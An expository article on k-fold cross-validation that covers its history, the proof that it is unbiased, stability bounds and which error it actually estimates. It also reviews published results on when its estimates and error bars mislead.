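# When cross-validation misjudges how well a model will generalise: its assumptions and documented failures

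## What is k-fold cross-validation, and why is it expected to work?

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on data that was not used to build it. An analyst splits a dataset into parts, fits the model to some of them, measures its errors on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. The method requires only a way to fit the model and a way to score its errors, while most alternatives also require a probability model for the data or a measure of the model's complexity. For this reason, Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, considers it arguably the most broadly applicable way to assess and compare models.

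### Prediction, loss and risk

In a prediction problem, each observation pairs some predictors $X$ (such as a patient's age and blood tests) with a response $Y$ (such as whether the patient returned to hospital within a month). A fitting method, such as linear regression or a neural network, uses a set of these pairs to produce a model, which is a rule $f$ that takes a new $X$ and returns a guess $f(X)$ at the response. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each guess is. The usual choice for numerical responses is squared error, $(Y-f(X))^2$. For yes/no responses it is often 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

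The risk of a model is the average loss it would incur on new observations from a stated population $P$:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs that $P$ could produce, with the rule $f$ held fixed. Under 0–1 loss the risk is an error rate, so a risk of 0.2 means the model gets one new case in five wrong. Many authors call the risk prediction error or generalisation error. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require data on the whole population.

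The training error, the average loss on the observations used to fit the model, is an obvious estimate of the model's error on new data and requires no extra data. It is usually too low because the fitting method also adjusts the model to chance features of those observations. As the psychologist Edward Cureton wrote in 1951, least-squares regression "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data" (reprinted in de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*).

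In linear regression with $p$ predictors, $n$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the training error is on average $2\sigma^2p/n$ lower than the error on fresh responses at the same predictor values. The lecture chapter *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* uses this result to correct the training error. With 20 predictors, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the gap is 0.4, which is large when even a perfect model would have an error of 1. Most modern fitting methods have no such ready-made correction.

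### A perfect training score with no skill behind it

The gap can be as large as the problem allows. Suppose every label $Y$ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, unrelated to the predictors. Every rule then has a 50% error rate on new cases. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier fitted to such data predicts the label of a new case by copying the label of the most similar training observation.

To compute the training error, the analyst uses the classifier to predict the label of each training observation. Each observation's most similar training observation is itself, so the classifier always returns the correct label, provided no two observations have identical predictors. The training error is therefore 0%, but the risk is 50%.

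Cross-validation removes each observation before predicting its label. The nearest remaining neighbour's label comes from a separate coin flip, and two flips disagree half the time, so the cross-validated error averages 50%, though it varies somewhat between datasets. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) uses this example, which it credits to Leo Breiman and colleagues, to criticise an alternative estimate that Efron proposed in 1983. That estimate gives the training error a weight of 0.368 and averages 31.6% on the coin-flip problem, so relying even partly on training error makes it too low.

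### The procedure

In k-fold cross-validation the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Shuffle the $n$ observations and cut them into $k$ parts of equal size, the folds. Common choices of $k$ are 5 and 10.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other $k-1$ folds together.
3. Use this model to predict the responses in the fold set aside, and average the losses.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn, fitting a new model each time.
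5. Average the $k$ results.

In symbols, let $\hat f_{-j}$ be the model fitted without fold $j$, and let $m=n/k$ be the number of observations in a fold. The error on fold $j$ and the cross-validation estimate are

$$\hat R_j=\frac1m\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{fold }j}\ell(\hat f_{-j}(X_i),Y_i),\qquad \hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat R_j$$

The analyst normally discards the $k$ models $\hat f_{-j}$, called the fold models, and uses a final model fitted to all $n$ observations.

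In one example, *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* fits a smoothing spline (a flexible curve) to 100 simulated points and cross-validates it with ten folds of ten points each. The ten fold errors range from 0.053 to 0.153, and their average, 0.099, is the cross-validation estimate of error.

Two related methods differ from k-fold cross-validation only in how they split the data. The hold-out method splits the data once, fitting the model on one portion, perhaps 60%, and testing it on the rest. It is quick, but each observation is used for either fitting or testing, not both, and a different random split can give a noticeably different estimate. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets $k=n$, so each fold is a single observation. The split involves no randomness and each model is fitted to all but one observation, but the analyst has to fit $n$ models.

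For linear regression, the leave-one-out estimate can be computed from a single fit. Each observation has a leverage $h_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation's own value affects its fitted value. Dividing the ordinary residual by $1-h_i$ gives exactly the error that the model would have made on observation $i$ if it had been fitted without it. According to *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022), Allen derived this shortcut in 1974 for a statistic he called PRESS, the predicted residual sum of squares.

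### Origins

Researchers were testing predictions on separate data long before the 1970s. In a 1931 study of educational prediction, Selmer Larson split a sample at random to see how much less accurate a regression fitted to one part would be on the other. Charles Mosier proposed in 1951 using each half in turn as the test set, which de Rooij and colleagues regard as the first k-fold cross-validation, with $k=2$. In 1968 Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey gave a general description of leave-one-out, remarking that it "squeezes the data almost dry" by repeating the test for every case.

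The modern method dates from 1974–75. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, credit David Allen, Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser with independently introducing leave-one-out. Geisser's 1975 paper also proposed the k-fold version as a substitute that needs less computation. Christensen and Johnson (2008), in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, name only Stone and Geisser as the inventors, perhaps because Allen's work concerned only linear regression. By the end of the 1970s, Golub, Heath and Wahba were treating "Allen's PRESS" and ordinary cross-validation as the same method.

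### Why the estimate is right on average

The case for cross-validation rests on a short proof, which assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each observation is drawn separately from one unchanging population, and that if you already knew the population's distribution, seeing some observations would not help you predict the others.

Let $D_{-j}$ be the data outside fold $j$, which contains $t=n-m=n(1-1/k)$ observations. Let $\mu_t$ be the risk of the fitted model, averaged over all training sets of $t$ observations that could be drawn from the population. The claim is that $\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu_t$, which means that its average over all possible datasets of $n$ observations equals $\mu_t$.

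1. Hold the training data $D_{-j}$ fixed. The fold model $\hat f_{-j}$ is now a fixed rule. This step assumes that the test fold played no part in building the model. If fold $j$ had influenced $\hat f_{-j}$ by any route, fixing $D_{-j}$ would not fix the rule. Arlot (2017), in *Cross-validation for estimator selection*, states the condition strictly: the analyst must settle on the fitting method before seeing any data.
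2. Take one observation $(X_i,Y_i)$ from fold $j$. Given $D_{-j}$, it is still a fresh random draw. This step assumes independence between the training and test observations.
3. The expected loss on that draw equals the fold model's risk: $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat f_{-j}(X_i),Y_i)\mid D_{-j}]=R(\hat f_{-j})$. This step assumes that the test observation comes from $P$, the same population over which the analyst wants to know the risk.
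4. Average over the $m$ observations in the fold. Each has the same expected loss, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_j\mid D_{-j}]=R(\hat f_{-j})$. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing new.
5. Let the training data vary again. Since $D_{-j}$ consists of $t$ i.i.d. draws from $P$, the average of $R(\hat f_{-j})$ is $\mu_t$ by definition, and so $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_j]=\mu_t$. The i.i.d. assumption enters a second time here, for the training observations.
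6. Average over the folds: $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}]=\mu_t$. The fold errors need not be independent of one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values in any case.

The proof does not depend on how the fitting method works, so it holds for both a straight line and a neural network. This generality accounts for much of cross-validation's appeal.

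The result also establishes less than users often assume. It applies to models trained on $t$ observations, not all $n$. Ten-fold cross-validation on 500 observations therefore estimates the performance of models trained on 450, which usually do slightly worse than a model trained on all 500. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, noticed this effect for leave-one-out and considered the "conservatism" a minor drawback. An estimate can also be right on average but far off on individual datasets. In one of Efron and Tibshirani's simulations, with 20 observations per dataset, cross-validation was nearly unbiased for two different classifiers, yet an estimate based on the bootstrap (resampling the data with replacement) had a typical error 80% as large as cross-validation's.

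### Stability

An analyst usually has one dataset and one final model, and wants to know the risk of that model rather than the average risk across datasets that could have been drawn. Extending the proof to this quantity requires the fitting method to be stable, meaning that a fitted model, or its loss, changes little when a few training observations are removed or replaced. The extreme case is a rule that ignores its training data. All its fold models are identical to the final model, so cross-validation amounts to one test on $n$ fresh observations. If the rule's true error rate is $p$, the mean squared error of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, the same as for the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

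Lei gives a theorem for leave-one-out, in a line of work that goes back to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff in 2002. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $B$, that the order of the observations does not affect the fit, and that dropping one training observation changes the loss on a new case by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then, with $\hat f$ for the final model,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_{\mathrm{LOO}}-R(\hat f))^2\big]\le \frac{B^2}{n}+6B\varepsilon$$

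The term $B^2/n$ comes from the limited number of test cases, and $6B\varepsilon$ comes from instability. To prove the bound, Lei expands the square into expected products of losses on pairs of observations. Because the observations are i.i.d., swapping their labels doesn't change any expectation. After suitable swaps, the products differ only in whether one training observation is present, absent or replaced, and stability limits the size of each difference.

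In the coin-flip example, dropping one of $n$ training observations changes the nearest-neighbour prediction for a new case only if that observation was the nearest neighbour, which has probability $1/n$, and the next-nearest has the opposite label, which has probability one half. The theorem therefore applies with $\varepsilon=1/(2n)$ and $B=1$, and it bounds the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate by $4/n$. With 400 observations, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. The training error differs from the true error by 0.5 however much data the analyst collects.

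Definitions of stability differ in ways that can matter. Lei gives the example of a quantity equal to the average of the data when $n$ is even, and to the average plus one when $n$ is odd. It hardly changes when an observation is replaced, but jumps when one is removed. Leave-one-out would misjudge a fitting method that behaved this way, because the fold models are always trained on one observation fewer than the final model. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, distinguish hypothesis stability, which requires the predictions to stay nearly the same when some training data are removed, from loss stability, which requires only that the risk stay nearly the same. Loss stability is the weaker condition, since two models can err on different cases at the same overall rate. Nachum and colleagues argue that loss stability is the one that matters for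 estimating risk.

### Estimating risk and choosing among models

People use cross-validation either to estimate the risk of a model they have already chosen or to choose among several candidates by keeping the one with the lowest cross-validation error. Stone called these uses assessment and choice, and preferred "assessment" to "validation" because the latter "has a ring of excessive confidence about it". According to Arlot and Celisse, the early users of data splitting wanted only to estimate risk, and the idea of using it to select models arose in the discussions of the early 1970s.

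Accurate risk estimates are neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the better model. Suppose two models have true risks of 0.20 and 0.22. Cross-validation scores of 0.30 and 0.32, respectively, are far from the true risks but still lead to the right choice. Scores of 0.21 and 0.205 are much closer but lead to the wrong one. More generally, Arlot notes that adding the same quantity, even a random one, to every candidate's score does not change the choice. Selection depends on the sign of the difference between two scores, and the unbiasedness proof, which covers one fitting method at a time, does not establish how often that sign will be right.

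### Five assumptions

Using a cross-validation score to predict how a model will perform relies on five assumptions. The proof of unbiasedness depends on the last three but does not cover the first two.

1. The fold models resemble the final model. Cross-validation never tests the model that goes into use.
2. The fold errors can supply an error bar. Analysts commonly treat the spread of the errors as if it came from independent measurements, although the fold models share much of their training data.
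3. The test folds played no part in building the model. This covers every step that used the data, including the selection of predictors and the tuning of settings.
4. The observations are independent. Several scans of one patient, or readings from neighbouring weather stations, are not.
5. Future data come from the same population as the data at hand.

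## Whose error does the estimate describe?

An analyst who runs k-fold cross-validation scores $k$ models, one per fold, then discards them and puts a different model into use. The score could describe the error of the model in use, the discarded models, or the fitting method in general. These errors differ, and cross-validation estimates some of them better than others.

### Three targets

With $\hat f$ for the final model and $\hat f_{-j}$ for the fold model fitted without fold $j$, the possible targets are:

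- **The error of the fitted model**, $R(\hat f)$. This is the risk of the one model that the analyst will use.
- **The average error of the method**, $\mu_n=\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)]$. This is the same risk averaged over all the datasets of $n$ observations that the population could produce.
- **The average error of the fold models**, $\bar R=\frac1k\sum_{j}R(\hat f_{-j})$.

Suppose a hospital fits a readmission model to 500 patients, and the model gets 17% of future patients wrong. If the hospital's sample was favourable, the same method might average 18% error over other samples of 500. In ten-fold cross-validation, the ten models are each trained on 450 of the hospital's patients, and their error might average 18.5%. A cross-validation score of 18.5% would then be correct for those ten models but 1.5 percentage points too high for the model the hospital uses.

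Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that someone about to deploy a model needs the error of that fitted model, while a researcher comparing algorithms needs the average error of the method, since the result should hold for other datasets of the same size. They add that people who propose confidence intervals for prediction error often do not specify which of the two they mean.

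Cross-validation most directly measures the fold models' error, though hardly anyone wants that error for its own sake. The difference between $\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}$ and $\bar R$ averages zero, by the unbiasedness proof.

### The cost of smaller training sets

The fold models have less data than the final model. A learning curve, which gives a method's average error for each training-set size $m$, shows how much this matters. Take the curve

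$$\mu_m=0.10+\frac{5}{m}$$

Here 0.10 is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With 100 observations, the final model has an average error of 0.15. Cross-validation estimates the error at a smaller training size:

| Folds | Training observations per fold model | Average cross-validation estimate | Excess over 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.1625 | 0.0125 |
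| 10 | 90 | 0.1556 | 0.0056 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 0.1505 | 0.0005 |

For any curve of the form $a+c/m$, the excess is $c/(n(k-1))$. Whether it matters depends on how noisy the estimate is. If the true error rate is 0.15, a test on 100 independent cases has a standard error of about 0.036. The two-fold excess is larger than this, but the ten-fold excess is much smaller. With 1,000 observations, the ten-fold excess falls to 0.0006 and the standard error to about 0.01, so the excess matters even less.

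Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) point out in *Cross-validation* that this bias can persist when the number of features $p$ grows with the number of observations $n$. For least squares with Gaussian features and a noise variance of 1, the average error is $1+p/(n-p-1)$. With 20 features, this is 1.25 for a model trained on 100 observations and 1.29 for one trained on 90. With 200 features, it is again 1.25 for 1,000 observations and 1.29 for 900. Ten-fold cross-validation therefore overestimates the error by about 0.04 in both cases, and the extra data reduce only the noise in the estimate.

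Bates and colleagues are even more cautious about sparse regression, which tries to select a few relevant features from many. Such methods can behave very differently on the full dataset than on the smaller training sets used in cross-validation. The remedy in every case is to use more folds as the dataset grows, though the number of folds also affects the variance of the estimate and the computing time.

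### An estimate that is independent of its target

Even without this bias, two datasets of the same size from the same population yield models of different quality. Bates and colleagues proved that in ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation score does not tend to be lower when the analyst gets a better model, as it would if it estimated the error of the fitted model.

The theorem assumes that the responses follow $Y_i=X_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and independent of the features. It also assumes that the analyst fits the coefficients by least squares and uses squared-error loss. Under these assumptions, with the features held fixed, the cross-validation estimate $\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is independent of the fitted model's error $R(\hat f)$.

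1. Add $X_i^\top\kappa$ to every response, for any fixed vector $\kappa$. Least squares then gives every fold model coefficients that differ from the old ones by exactly $\kappa$. Each prediction shifts by the same amount as the response it is meant to match, so the test errors and the cross-validation estimate stay the same.
2. Let $\hat\theta$ be the final model's coefficients, and choose $\kappa=-\hat\theta$. The altered responses are now the final model's residuals. Cross-validation therefore gives the same answer on the residuals as on the original responses, which means that the estimate depends on the responses only through the residuals.
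3. The fitted model's error depends on the responses only through $\hat\theta$. It equals $\sigma^2+(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta)$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$, so it measures how far the coefficients landed from the truth.
4. With the features fixed, $\hat\theta$ and the residuals are uncorrelated. Both are linear functions of the same Gaussian noise, and for such quantities zero correlation implies independence. The estimate and the error are therefore independent too.

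Intuitively, the residuals show how noisy the responses are, but they don't include the part of the noise that pushes the coefficients away from their true values, because the fit absorbs that part.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the result with two analysts who have the same 100 rows of features but separately drawn responses. The first analyst could use the second's cross-validation score to estimate the error of her own model, and on average it would be as accurate as her own score.

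A simulation illustrated the theorem with 100 observations and 20 independent standard normal features, drawing 2,000 sets of responses for each feature matrix. The cross-validation estimate had a larger mean squared error as an estimate of the fitted model's error than as an estimate of either the error averaged over possible responses for the same features or the method's average error.

For this design with a noise variance of 1, the standard formulas for Gaussian regression give the fitted model's error a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.09 across sets of responses. They give the leave-one-out estimate a standard deviation of about 0.20. Because the estimate and the fitted model's error vary independently, the estimate typically misses that error by $\sqrt{0.20^2+0.09^2}\approx0.22$, only about a tenth more than the 0.20 by which it typically misses the method's average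 error.

Bates and colleagues let $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion, with Gaussian features, and found that the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's error tends to zero even when the features vary from one dataset to the next. This happens because the fitted model's error varies mostly with the responses. The variance due to the responses shrinks like $1/n$, while the variance due to the features shrinks like $1/n^2$.

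The same argument applies to other standard estimates, including the bootstrap, Mallows's $C_p$ (a correction to the training error based on the number of features) and a single split followed by refitting on all the data. An analyst who needs the error of one particular model has to test that model on observations not used to fit it.

The proof applies only to least squares. Its first step fails for ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, because the coefficients no longer shift by exactly $\kappa$. But the phenomenon appears to extend beyond the cases the proof covers. Bates and colleagues cite several authors, beginning with Ping Zhang in 1995, who had noticed that cross-validation estimates are only weakly correlated with the fitted model's error.

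This is consistent with the stability theorem for leave-one-out, which bounds the distance between the estimate and the fitted model's risk. If a method produces models of nearly equal quality from every dataset, a good estimate of their average error is also close to each model's error, even if it contains no information about which model is slightly better.

### When the targets nearly coincide

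The main reply to Bates and colleagues is that the distinction between targets often makes little practical difference. Random noise in an error estimate based on $n$ test cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so a gap between two targets that shrinks faster eventually becomes negligible compared with the noise. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when the number of features stays fixed while $n$ grows, and that cross-validation then estimates all their targets equally well.

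In the 20-feature regression, for example, increasing the number of observations from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation of the fitted model's error from 0.09 to 0.007, and that of the leave-one-out estimate from 0.20 to 0.046. With 1,000 observations, the estimate's typical miss is only about 1% larger when the target is the fitted model's error rather than the method's average error.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues give a more general condition. The difference between the fitted model's error and the method's average error is negligible for confidence intervals if the method's risk approaches its limit faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Many simple methods meet this condition. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, usually do not when there are many features, and for them the difference can be substantial.

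The reply is convincing for a regression with a few dozen features and thousands of observations, but much weaker for flexible methods on wide datasets. Its strength also depends on which error the analyst reports.

### A classifier whose class-specific errors are hard to track

Besides the overall error rate, medical researchers usually want to know the share of healthy people a test wrongly flags and the share of patients it misses. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, found that ten-fold cross-validation can estimate these class-specific errors less accurately than the training error does.

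In Huang's basic example, each case has a single measurement, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1. The classifier assigns a case to class 1 if the measurement exceeds a threshold, chosen to minimise 0.25 times the training error rate in class 0 plus 0.75 times the rate in class 1. Huang simulated 1,000 datasets with 100 observations per class, and compared the training errors and the ten-fold cross-validation estimates with the fitted classifier's true errors. The training errors were too low, as usual, and cross-validation reduced this optimism. But within each class, the cross-validation estimates were typically further from the true error than the training errors were.

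In this example, the best threshold is about −0.60. Raising it by 0.1 lowers the error rate in class 0 by about 3.3 percentage points and raises the rate in class 1 by about 1.1. After weighting, these changes cancel: $0.25\times3.3=0.75\times1.1$. They must cancel at the best threshold, since otherwise moving it would improve the classifier. A small shift of size $\delta$ therefore changes the error rate in each class in proportion to $\delta$, but the overall error only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

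The fitted threshold is also unusually variable. The training errors of the best threshold and one at a distance $\delta$ from it differ only because of the roughly $n\delta$ observations between them. The random part of the difference is therefore of order $\sqrt{n\delta}/n=\sqrt{\delta/n}$, while the true difference is of order $\delta^2$. The random part can outweigh the true difference until $\delta^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{\delta/n}$, which happens when $\delta$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$. Most estimated parameters converge faster, at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

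The fold models' thresholds differ from the final model's by the same order, $n^{-1/3}$, even though the models share most of their data. Training error is a jagged function of the threshold, so removing a tenth of the observations can move its lowest point a long way. This affects the two kinds of error differently.

- **Class-specific errors.** Cross-validation measures them at the fold models' thresholds, so it misses the final model's errors by an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$. The training error uses the final threshold itself. Its random error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and its optimism is only of order $n^{-2/3}$.
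- **Overall error.** The difference between the fold models and the final model is of order $(n^{-1/3})^2=n^{-2/3}$, which is smaller than the random error of order $n^{-1/2}$. Cross-validation does not have the same problem here.

The ratio of $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-1/2}$ is $n^{1/6}$, which is about 3 for a thousand observations and 10 for a million. Cross-validation's disadvantage on class-specific errors therefore grows slowly with sample size.

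Rates omit constant factors, and the results of Huang's larger simulations are more mixed. The table below shows the average absolute distance from the true value in one scenario with three informative features.

| Observations per class | Error being estimated | Training error | 10-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Overall | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| 100 | Class 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 100 | Class 1 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
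| 500 | Overall | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 500 | Class 0 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 500 | Class 1 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

Cross-validation was less accurate than training error only on class 0, which had the smaller weight, and only in the larger sample. When Huang added three uninformative features, training error became more optimistic, and cross-validation was more accurate on class 0 with 400 observations per class, though not with 500. The result is therefore a reason to distrust cross-validated error rates for a single class when a threshold has been tuned this way, but it doesn't justify going back to training error in general.

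Huang's remedy, cross-audit projection, keeps the final model's training error and uses the folds only to correct its optimism. For each fold model, it compares the error on held-out data with the error on the data used to train that model. It then scales the average gap down, because the final model has more training data and its training error is therefore less optimistic, and adds the result to the final model's training error. With 100 observations per class in the scenario above, the estimate for class 0 was typically off by 0.039, down from 0.051. An older bootstrap correction, which Frank Harrell and colleagues published in 1996, did almost as well at 0.040.

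The choice of method can matter on real data too. Huang fitted the classifier to four measurements from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy volunteers. Its estimated error rate among the women with cancer was 3.1% by training error, 8.5% by cross-audit projection and 12.5% by ten-fold cross-validation. The true rate is unknown, so the example shows only how far apart the estimates can be.

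### Can training error be the better estimate?

Huang presents this as the first demonstration that k-fold cross-validation can do worse than training error. But in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) had already made the broader claim that, for a wide range of models, k-fold cross-validation does not outperform training error as an estimate of the fitted model's risk.

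Their theorem depends on how quickly a model's predictions converge as the sample size $n$ grows. Suppose the prediction at a typical point approaches its limit at the rate $n^{-\gamma}$. It can differ from that limit because predictions vary from one dataset to another and because their average may be biased. The variability shrinks like $n^{-\gamma_v}$ and the bias like $n^{-\gamma_b}$. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, so $\gamma$ is the smaller of $\gamma_v$ and $\gamma_b$. For models with a fixed number of parameters, $\gamma=\gamma_v=1/2$.

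| Estimate | Direction of its bias | Size of its bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Too low | of order $n^{-2\gamma_v}$ |
| k-fold cross-validation, with $k$ fixed | Too high | of order $n^{-2\gamma}$ |
| Leave-one-out | Too high | smaller than order $1/n$ |

Since $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\gamma_v$, the bias of k-fold cross-validation never shrinks faster than the bias of training error. When $\gamma$ is 1/4 or less, the k-fold bias shrinks no faster than the random noise, and a standard confidence interval around the k-fold estimate fails no matter how large the dataset is.

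Nearest-neighbour regression shows why. It predicts a response by averaging the responses of the $q$ most similar training observations, so when the analyst computes the training error, each observation is one of its own $q$ neighbours. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the noise contributes $\sigma^2(1-1/q)$ to the average squared error on a training observation and $\sigma^2(1+1/q)$ on a new one. The training error is therefore too low by about $2\sigma^2/q$, which vanishes if $q$ grows with the dataset. Cross-validation avoids this problem but fits the model to fewer observations, so the neighbours are less similar. With many features, the error from dissimilar neighbours shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. If $q$ grows like $n^{2/3}$ and there are four features, the theorem gives a bias of order $n^{-2/3}$ for training error and, in the hardest cases, $n^{-1/6}$ for k-fold cross-validation.

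Iyengar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten features and 9,600 observations. For nearest-neighbour regression with $q$ of order $n^{2/3}$, 90% intervals centred on the training error contained the true risk in 88% of runs, compared with 61% for five-fold cross-validation. For a random forest that trained each tree on a small subsample, the figures were 85% and 42%. Leave-one-out intervals contained the true risk in 88% of runs for nearest neighbours and 90% for the forest, but required thousands of refits. The intervals were of similar width, so the five-fold intervals missed the true risk mainly because the five-fold estimates were too high.

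However, a better rate does not guarantee a smaller bias at practical sample sizes. In a simulated portfolio problem, Iyengar and colleagues used far fewer neighbours, about 21 for 2,400 observations. Training error was too low by 1.72, while five-fold cross-validation was too high by only 0.08. With 9,600 observations, the biases were still 1.11 and 0.03. None of the intervals around the training error contained the true value.

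Iyengar and colleagues accept that k-fold cross-validation may be preferable where the stakes are high, because it tends to overestimate error. They also restrict their advice to estimating the error of a model already chosen. Training error is useless for choosing how flexible a model should be, because the most flexible of a set of nested models always has the lowest training error.

### Models that fit their training data exactly

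Under the theorem's conditions, the bias of training error shrinks to zero because $\gamma_v$ is positive. This does not happen for an interpolating model, which reproduces noisy training responses exactly. Its training error is zero at every sample size, but its risk can never fall below the noise, so the bias does not shrink to zero. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is an example, with a training error of 0% on coin-flip labels and a true error of 50%. Every interpolating model on noisy data must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

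The 1-nearest-neighbour rule violates the condition on convergence. It copies a single noisy response, which is just as noisy in a dataset of a million as in one of a hundred. Its predictions therefore never converge, so $\gamma_v=0$, whereas the theorem requires a positive rate. The formula $2\sigma^2/q$ leads to the same conclusion, because with $q=1$ the optimism is $2\sigma^2$ regardless of $n$.

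It also appears to violate the stability condition, although Iyengar and colleagues give it as an example of a method that satisfies it. The condition requires the root-mean-square change in a prediction when one training observation is dropped to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With coin-flip labels, as calculated earlier, dropping one observation changes a prediction with probability $1/(2n)$. The mean squared change is therefore $1/(2n)$, so the root-mean-square change is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and does not shrink fast enough. Iyengar and colleagues obtain a mean squared change of order $1/n^2$ because they square the probability as well as the size of the change.

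The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly, or at least continuously, with the prediction, so it also doesn't cover 0–1 loss, the usual way of scoring classifiers. The comparison therefore doesn't support using training error with 1-nearest-neighbour or any other model flexible enough to memorise noisy data. Leave-one-out works well on the coin-flip problem because the stability theorem that covers it requires only a small average change in the loss.

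Iyengar and colleagues state that their results also do not cover regressions in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. In a ridge regression with 1,800 observations and 1,200 features, training error was too low by 2.81, and five-fold cross-validation was too high by 5.75. Leave-one-out was off by only 0.01, but its 90% interval contained the fitted model's error in 58% of runs.

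## How far can the error bar be trusted?

A cross-validation estimate can be almost exactly right on average and still have a misleading error bar, as happened with leave-one-out in the ridge regression with 1,200 features. Error bars usually come from a formula for independent measurements, but cross-validation losses are not independent.

### The usual recipe

Cross-validation produces $n$ losses $e_1,\dots,e_n$, one for each observation, and their average is the estimate $\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}$. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt n$:

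$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}})^2$$

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. If a classifier gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, the standard error of its error rate is 4 percentage points, so the 90% interval runs from about 13% to 27%.

This formula works well for a finished model tested on $n$ separate cases. But in k-fold cross-validation, each observation is a test case once and a training case $k-1$ times. An outlier, for example, tends to have a large loss and also distorts the models tested on the other folds. The losses therefore tend to rise and fall together, and their average varies more from one dataset to the next than the formula implies. On average, $\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2$ is too low by exactly the average covariance between two losses.

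Even a tiny correlation between losses matters, because there are so many pairs. If the average correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the mean loss is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be for $n$ independent losses. With 100 observations, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles it.

### An interval that misses three times too often

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, of which only four affected a yes/no response. They fitted a sparse logistic regression with a fixed penalty and computed nominal 90% intervals for its error by the usual method. The intervals should have missed the true error in 10% of runs, but they missed it in 31%.

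The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.65}\approx1.6$. This explains the whole failure, because an interval meant to extend 1.645 standard errors extended only about 1.01, and a normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of its target 69% of the time. An average correlation of only about 0.018 is enough to produce this effect.

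The problem is milder in more ordinary settings but does not go away. For least squares with 20 features, coverage remained poor until there were about 400 observations. With ten observations per feature, the miss rate was about 50% higher than it should have been. Coverage did not improve when the numbers of features and observations grew together. To check whether the bias from smaller training sets explained the poor coverage, Bates and colleagues centred the intervals on the correct value. The intervals still missed too often on both sides, so they were too narrow.

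### Three parts of the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the variance of the estimate depends on just three numbers. They assume i.i.d. data and a fitting method that ignores the order of the observations. By symmetry, all the losses then have the same variance $v$, any two losses in the same fold have the same covariance $c_{\text{same}}$, and any two in different folds have the same covariance $c_{\text{diff}}$. With $m=n/k$ observations per fold,

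$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}})=\frac1n\,v+\frac{m-1}{n}\,c_{\text{same}}+\frac{n-m}{n}\,c_{\text{diff}}$$

- The first term is the variance for independent losses, and the only one the usual recipe takes into account.
- The second arises because all the cases in a fold face the same model. If that model happens to be poor, all their losses tend to be high.
- The third arises because the fold models share training data, and because the test cases of one fold help to train the models for the others.

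For 100 observations in ten folds, the weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The largest weight is on the covariance between folds, so even a very small covariance can make up most of the variance.

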